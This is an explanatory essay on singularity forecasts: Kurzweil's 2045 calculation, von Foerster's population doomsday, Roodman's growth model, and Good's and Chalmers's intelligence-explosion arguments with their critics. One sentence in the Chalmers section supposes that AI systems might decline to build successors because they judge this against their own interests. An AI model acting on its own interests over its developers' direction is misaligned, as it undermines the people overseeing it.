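# Technological singularity forecasts and the argument from automated AI research

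## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technical progress is too fast or too strange for people to foresee or follow. Most people who predict it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. Machines would take over invention, including the invention of better machines, and human understanding would fall behind. The idea is much older than any machine that could plausibly do this. Writers have also defined it in different ways, so two people who disagree about "the singularity" are often talking about different things.

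### The history of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value. For example, y = 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density.

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in one sentence of *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not say what would cause it or when it would happen, and it is unclear from the sentence which of the two men chose the word.

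The idea of what would cause a singularity came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, enlarging it to the level of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

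Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's argument, and used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. That intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Its arrival would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, which would not be enough to bring about a singularity. Without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

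The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a mass readership and moved its meaning back towards the speed of change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a future period, before the middle of this century, when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. In this version, people keep up by merging with their machines. Kurzweil adds that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", so the best-known singularity is a period of very rapid growth rather than a singularity in the mathematical sense.

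### Three claims under one name

By 2007 people used the word "singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He did this on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming. The strong version adds that the curves are smooth enough to predict, with fair precision, when particular inventions will arrive. Kurzweil belongs here.
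- **The event horizon.** Technology will soon produce minds better than human ones, and the future will then be different in kind. The strong version holds that it is absolutely unpredictable, since to know what a cleverer mind would do you would have to be that clever yourself. This is Vinge's school.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges far past human level before physics stops it. This is Good's school, and Yudkowsky's own.

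Any of these could be true while the other two are false. Suppose human engineers keep doubling the power of computers every two years for another century, using ever better tools but never a machine that invents. Change would accelerate without AI improving itself, and nobody would have to predict what a smarter mind would do. Or suppose somebody builds a machine well beyond human intelligence, but neither the machine nor anyone else can find a way to improve it. People could not foresee what it would do, but there would be no intelligence explosion. An explosion could also happen without steady acceleration beforehand. AI might stagnate for twenty years and then take off when some system becomes a useful AI engineer. The rest of the world could also remain predictable during an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of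 economic models of AI progress, allows for a case in which AI rapidly gets better at the narrow task of improving AI while its broader usefulness lags.

The core claims are broadly compatible, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts both the event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion claim, which implies that the trend would break by speeding up.

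People still mix these meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, which is very different from what Good or Vinge had in mind. Evidence for accelerating change, such as a steady trend in chip prices, is of very little use in predicting whether AI systems will enter a feedback loop of designing better AI systems.

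### Exponential growth, and growth that is faster still

A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double at every stage. Such growth can feel sudden. In Kurzweil's example, lily pads that cover less than 1 percent of a lake seem safe to ignore, but the lake is only seven doublings from being full. Yet no point on a steady exponential curve is special. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the chart's vertical axis, and it moves when that scale changes. A forecaster who uses an exponential trend to date the singularity therefore has to choose the date on some other basis, such as when the trend crosses a level the forecaster considers important.

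Growth is different when the doubling time shrinks. The table gives the month when each doubling is complete for three quantities that all start at 1 and take a year to double the first time.

| Level reached | Every doubling takes 12 months | Doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3, … months | Doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
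| 16 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 27.4 | 23.25 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit within two years. This is a finite-time singularity, which means growth so fast that the equation describing it reaches infinity on a definite date. The curve is y = 1/x again, with x as the time left until that date.

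The middle column shows why a shrinking doubling time is not sufficient. Each doubling is again quicker than the last, but the sum of the doubling times, 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + …, grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is enormously fast but has no singularity, because its doubling times behave like this in the long run.

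Cunningham and colleagues adapt the distinction to AI by asking how much faster new improvements arrive when the level of a technology, A, is 1 percent higher, with the number of human researchers and the supply of computers held fixed. If they arrive less than 1 percent faster, the growth rate falls and progress fizzles out. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, growth is exponential. If they arrive more than 1 percent faster, the growth rate keeps rising, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. If the figure stays constant above 1 percent, A reaches infinity in finite time under the equation; a constant 2 percent gives the last column of the table. In reality the figure can change, so an acceleration may begin and later stall.

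Nothing physical becomes infinite, so an equation that reaches infinity in a given month must stop describing the world before then, because energy, chips or something else runs short. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, which makes the mathematics cleaner. The term usually has a looser and more useful meaning, which is a sharp speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. A few very quick doublings would be enough to produce this.

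### How companies make and improve AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Computers set these weights during *training*. A language model in training predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights so that a similar prediction would be slightly better. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. A later stage uses problems with answers that a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when the model reaches a right answer, further training makes it more likely to produce similar text again.

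Once training ends, the company *runs* the model, which engineers call inference. The weights usually stay fixed. Every answer takes computing time, and a company with enough chips can run many copies at once. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run programs, look at the results and continue until the job is finished. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word *harness* for everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. Both people and the agent itself can improve the harness without changing the weights.

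Researchers run *experiments* between one model and the next because they can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will help. They usually try the method on a smaller model first and compare the results. These experiments use chips too, so a company must divide its *compute*, or computing power, among training models, running them and testing ideas, and using more for one leaves less for the others.

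A better model can come from more compute, from more or better *data* to learn from, or from better *algorithms*, meaning the methods of training and the design of the network. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result needs half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues track the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling of efficiency about every nine months. The figure concerns one old and fairly modest target, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also look at what models can do and whether the savings depend on the size of the model.

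*AI research* is all the work of making AI systems better, including much that a layperson wouldn't call research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce compute. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, improve efficiency and build datasets. The distinction matters because AI might be able to do the engineers' work well before it can do the scientists'.

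Toner and colleagues also count the design and manufacture of better chips, insofar as this improves AI. Other writers treat hardware separately because factories take far longer to build than models take to train. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. A *software intelligence explosion* needs only the software loop, in which algorithms, data and code improve without additional chips. This type could arrive with the least warning because software has the shortest delays.

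### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the argument now depends on the idea of *recursive self-improvement*, often shortened to RSI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s on "seed AI", where it meant that a system improves its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. A program that gets better at designing programs that learn might qualify, but a chess program that only learns to play better chess does not.

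Current definitions of the phrase range from those that cover nearly everything to those that cover nearly nothing. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies since the dawn of humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. OpenAI's definition, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports it, is slightly stricter. AI must help develop more capable AI, which can in turn contribute to further advances. Fortune (2026) adds that this should happen "with little human intervention". The strictest definition is in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There the phrase means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

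These differences can make companies seem to disagree about the facts when they are describing much the same situation. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet", while OpenAI, in a statement that *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes, reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in the systems of the time. Both companies were describing AI that wrote a large part of their code while people still chose the direction.

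The word "self" misleads too, since it suggests a lone program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the process can also involve a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and machines, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. Somebody or something also has to judge what counts as a gain, and Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on how this is done. In *bounded* self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests, while in the *open-ended* kind it also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern the bounded kind, with an automatic signal guiding the system and a person checking the outcome, though they warn that they can see work inside the leading companies only if the companies publish it.

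To judge a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun, we need to know how much of the research AI is doing and whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Even a company that handed over every task in AI research to machines could see progress slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

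## Where does the date 2045 come from?

The date 2045 comes from Ray Kurzweil, who calculated how much computing power people will be able to buy. His method was to extend a long historical curve past the present and read off a year. Other forecasters have applied the same method to world population and the size of the world economy. This kind of extrapolation doesn't require a theory of how to build an intelligent machine.

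### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that progress compounds because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that most measures of information technology, including the computing power a dollar buys, double about every year, and that the pace of major innovation doubles every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century will see as much progress as about 20,000 years at the speed of the year 2000. He also expects the doubling times to shrink, because success attracts money that speeds up further progress.

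Any single technology eventually stops improving. When vacuum tubes did, engineers moved to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Kurzweil counted five such families of hardware and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. Each family follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but the next family takes over and the overall trend stays exponential. The law therefore holds only if somebody always finds the next technology in time. It generalises from about a century of prices, and nothing in physics guarantees it.

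### From the brain to a date

Kurzweil first estimates the computing power of a human brain by scaling up from parts that researchers had already imitated in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the image processing of the human retina. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) calculations per second. Estimates from hearing and from the cerebellum came to 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be safe and multiplies by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity.

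*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, reconstructs the remaining steps, which are about spending. Kurzweil assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion lots of $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending, in lots of $1,000 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
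| Computing power added that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Computing power of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines added, relative to all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he projected that the computers built that year would have a billion times the calculating capacity of all humanity. He thought that merely equalling humanity, in the early 2030s, would not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts found no reason why a billion times human capacity would disrupt the world but equal capacity would not, and suggested that the billion-fold threshold makes more sense as an upper bound on the date. The calculation also compares machines built in one year with all living human brains, though this matters little if computers last only a few years.

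Kurzweil points out that the date hardly depends on the brain estimate. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thought, the singularity comes only about eight years later. He is correct, and the same holds for any fast exponential. But the date depends heavily on the growth rate, and 2045 requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second in about thirteen years, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double about every five months. If it doubled every year, as Kurzweil reports for his own time, the same increase would take thirty years and end in the early 2060s.

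When Kurzweil wrote, there was some evidence that growth in computing capacity was accelerating. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay that checks the book's projections, capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Extending that acceleration leads to about 10³⁵ calculations per second in the mid-2040s. But the price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil projected. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, and his own later data fall short of that by a factor of about a hundred. Even if the figure doubled every year from there, $1,000 in 2045 would buy about 240,000 times less computing than the derivation requires. A tenfold increase in the world's computing budget would still leave a 24,000-fold shortfall.

 

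Kurzweil's other famous date, 2029, is when he expects a machine to match one person. He expected the hardware to be cheap by about 2020 and the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. A computer would then pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell it from a human in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. He calls this a precursor to the singularity. Kurzweil has kept both dates, according to the publisher's summary of the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. But his prediction for 2045 used to be about the total output of the computer industry, and now it is that people will connect their brains to AI and become a millionfold more intelligent.

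### Friday, 13 November 2026

The date set by an older forecast of this type has just arrived. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, forecast in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its size, N:

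dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a curve with a finite-time singularity. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Von Foerster did not take the infinity literally, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time. The paper was partly a joke and partly an argument for birth control.

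At the start of 2020, the time left was 6.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives a predicted population of 26.6 billion. The actual population was about 7.8 billion.

| Start of year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
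| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than three decades after the paper appeared, world population was higher than the equation predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the growth rate had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and it has since halved. The pattern of growth had changed about a quarter of a century before the population fell below the forecast. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the paper's doomsday date passed.

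For most of history, a better way to grow wheat led to more people, as Roodman describes. In the last century, however, families in most of the world had fewer children as they grew richer, so technology kept improving but no longer led to more people. *End of the world in 2026?*, a later re-examination of the model, attributes the model's failure to its neglect of finite resources. That explanation is less convincing because people had not run out of food.

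### Dates for intelligent machines

Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. This was a judgement rather than a projection, and it was wrong. Vinge relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware when he wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave explicit years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years.

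Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, had by then put the feedback itself into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. The amount of computing a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists:

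- dc/dt = R × x, so money buys artificial scientists, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = A × c, so computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists.

Solomonoff assumed that human scientists alone would double the computing power a dollar buys every four years. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the doubling takes two years, and the time keeps shrinking as more are added. With any positive yearly spending on artificial scientists, the combined capacity of human and artificial scientists reaches infinity in finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human scientists' capacity at the starting price, this "infinity point" arrives after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years.

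These durations are counted from the point when machines can do the work of human computer scientists. To get a calendar date, Solomonoff also needed to estimate when somebody would find a general theory of problem solving, and he allowed 1 to 50 years for this. He regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead. The second equation also makes the optimistic assumption that improvements in computing never get harder to find.

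### The world economy

The most careful forecast of this kind is David Roodman's, for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considered it a better guide than population to the capacity to innovate. His series, whose early figures are educated guesses, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at subsistence level) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars.

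Roodman uses a small example to show why such an economy might explode. Suppose output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and all four start at 1. If the first three double, output doubles, and if technology doubles as well, output quadruples. The economy can now reinvest four times as much, so each input grows by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling everything multiplies output by nine, to 36. This doesn't happen in standard models, which assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on research.

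A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks with lasting effects. He fitted this model to the historical series and simulated 10,000 futures from 2019. Nearly all reached infinity, with a median year of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. Roodman (2026) still gets 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

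He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given year and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, and all four observations since 1990 were low. Random errors would not cluster like this. The world economy began to behave differently in the nineteenth century, and may have done so again in the twentieth. The 16-year margin accounts for the shocks and the uncertainty in the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. When the same model starts in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes in 1527.

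*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers a reason why growth has recently been steady. If new ideas get harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth exponential. Growth accelerates only when extra output leads to more people, who then have more ideas. Von Foerster's forecast failed because extra output stopped leading to more people. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume, and he treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that the economy could exhaust, the explosion turned into a collapse.

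### Why a good fit does not fix a date

Several curves can fit the same historical data but give different forecasts. *End of the world in 2026?* found that moving von Foerster's doomsday to about 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also gives a reasonably good fit.

The problem is worse when the forecaster chooses the data points. An early graph in Kurzweil's book shows the milestones of history, from the Big Bang to the Internet, arriving closer and closer together. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the data, and he describes their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). He drew 302 events from fifteen timelines, only twelve of which were independent. One timeline had no dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He grouped the events into 28 milestones, assumed that all were about equally important, and calculated the amount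 of change from the gaps between them, so the graph shows acceleration because the gaps shrink. Modis adds that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which might be enough to produce the whole pattern.

An exponential curve fitted to these milestones puts the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year of that. An S-curve fits slightly better and puts the next in 2033 and the one after in 2078. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed that the milestones due by 2018 had not appeared. But deciding what counts as a milestone takes judgment, and a defender of the exponential could nominate deep learning for 2015. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis himself now counts AI as a milestone on the scale of the Internet.

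*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* defends the method. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list without knowing of Kurzweil's, and it fits a curve very similar to von Foerster's, with a singularity around 2027. Independent lists guard against one person's whims but not against a bias that everybody shares, such as a better memory for recent events. Agreement with von Foerster's equation is also weak evidence, because the equation has failed.

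Modis's alternative also has problems. He argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve, and that by the time the bend is noticeable the ceiling is only about seven times higher. This helps only once the bend has begun, because earlier data are compatible with almost any ceiling. The S-curve he fitted to two thousand years of population data levels off at 1.75 trillion people, more than 200 times the present number, while his curve for the twentieth century alone was already flattening.

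Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that new technologies replace exhausted ones, and that the physical limits of computing are too remote to matter before 2045. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. To the objection that invention is unpredictable, Kurzweil responds that nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. This analogy explains how a trend can be smooth, but it doesn't show that the trend will last. World population, the sum of countless separate family decisions, followed a smooth curve for many centuries until people began to want fewer children.

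### Is computing power a fair measure of intelligence?

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would only tell us when the hardware will be ready. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He gives the example of a one-kilogram rock, whose atoms change state about 10⁴² times a second. That far exceeds his figure for all human brains, but the changes are random, and calculations have to be organised to be useful. He argued that the software would arrive on time because brain scanning and brain modelling were improving exponentially, but AI Impacts notes that he never converted this into years or compared it with the progress of hardware.

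Computing power is still a reasonable guide to what is possible. Companies train today's language models using more computing than anyone could have afforded in 1993, so Vinge and Kurzweil were right to watch the hardware. But it is hard to predict how much intelligence more computing will produce. Solomonoff suspected that a machine n times larger would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, whereas human colleagues have to talk. Modis doubts that faster thinking is worth much by itself, and remarks that the cleverest people are seldom the richest, most powerful or most creative.

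The rate also changes over time, because better algorithms let the same chips run more capable programs. We can't tell from a curve of hardware prices who will find the next such improvement, or whether a machine could.

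## Why would a machine that designs machines set off an explosion?

Hardware forecasts only cover the period until an intelligent machine becomes possible, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about what follows. It assumes only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so it doesn't depend on dates or growth curves.

### What Good's premises establish

Laid out as steps, the argument that Good gave is short:

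1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So it could design better machines than people can.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third nearly follows, but Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas large teams design modern computers, using tools and knowledge they inherited from earlier teams. A machine could be better than every individual engineer in the industry and still design worse computers than the industry does.

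The jump to an explosion is much bigger. As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good assumed without saying so that the process repeats, with each machine designing the next. An explosion also requires the improvements to be big enough and come quickly enough, and Good's premises don't establish their size or timing. A blog post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never becomes suddenly rich.

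Ord argues that people have neglected the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. If every generation takes six months, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each machine improves on the last. A finite-time singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. A fixed generation time rules out only this strictest kind of explosion, though, because a few very large improvements could still produce years of progress within months.

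### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues in four steps, each with the proviso that no "defeater" gets in the way:

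1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would count. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

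Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligence that its users can easily improve to make greater intelligence. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would have the same limitation. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Since today's leading systems come from machine learning, the premise that AI will be made by an extendible method looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

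The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and at that rate the forty-ninth machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If the gains instead halve with each machine, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than those people.

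Even if the thesis holds, Chalmers's conclusion does not imply that years of progress would be packed into months. If each of those forty-nine generations took a year, superintelligence would still arrive within decades, as he predicts. To get an explosion in the faster sense, he adds speed. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and thinks twice as fast. Each generation then takes half as much calendar time as the last, so the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would limit this process, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near those limits.

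The argument also depends on what "10 percent more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. He avoids this problem by removing intelligence from the argument. It then needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as doing science, that rises with the first. An explosion in programming would matter much less if scientific ability did not rise too.

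Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely reason one would not happen. People might decide not to build such machines, or might stop others from building them. The machines might also decline to create successors, either by design or because they conclude that successors would be against their interests.

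### Will the improvements keep coming?

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two criticisms that seem right. First, this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the same returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, the example may not be about intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

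Thorstad also argues that growth should be expected to slow, and compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that productivity falls because of the problems, not the researchers, so having machines do the research would not prevent the decline.

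But chips kept improving exponentially throughout that period because the industry kept increasing its research effort. Falling productivity slows progress only when research effort fails to keep up. A more efficient AI model lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas a new drug doesn't create any pharmacologists. In Thorstad's pond, each catch would bring in more anglers. Whether their numbers would grow faster than the fish become scarce has to be measured, because the general tendency for ideas to get harder to find doesn't settle it.

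Thorstad applies the same evidence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/intelligence, the rate becomes proportional to intelligence squared, and the curve has a finite-time singularity. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computing capacity had been doubling under roughly constant effort. The chip figures contradict him, since the effort rose steeply.

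Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing have usually produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other demanding tasks. This objection is weaker than it looks because, like Chalmers's argument, it depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess and Go ratings are roughly logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks believers in an intelligence explosion to name the measure they have in mind. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

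His objection about physical limits is the least troubling. Chip designers already work with parts only about ten atoms wide, and packing them closer creates heat that is hard to remove. Limits like these guarantee that any explosion ends, but we can't tell from them whether it ends just above human ability or far beyond it.

Thorstad is also arguing against an ambitious claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore strong against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and against Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably emerge within months or a few years at most, if not days. It is much weaker against the possibility of a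 burst that fits, say, five years of AI progress into one and then fades.

### Can intelligence grow apart from its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the argument on different grounds in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year.

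Chollet argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children raised without human company never acquire language. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. On this view, adjusting the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent.

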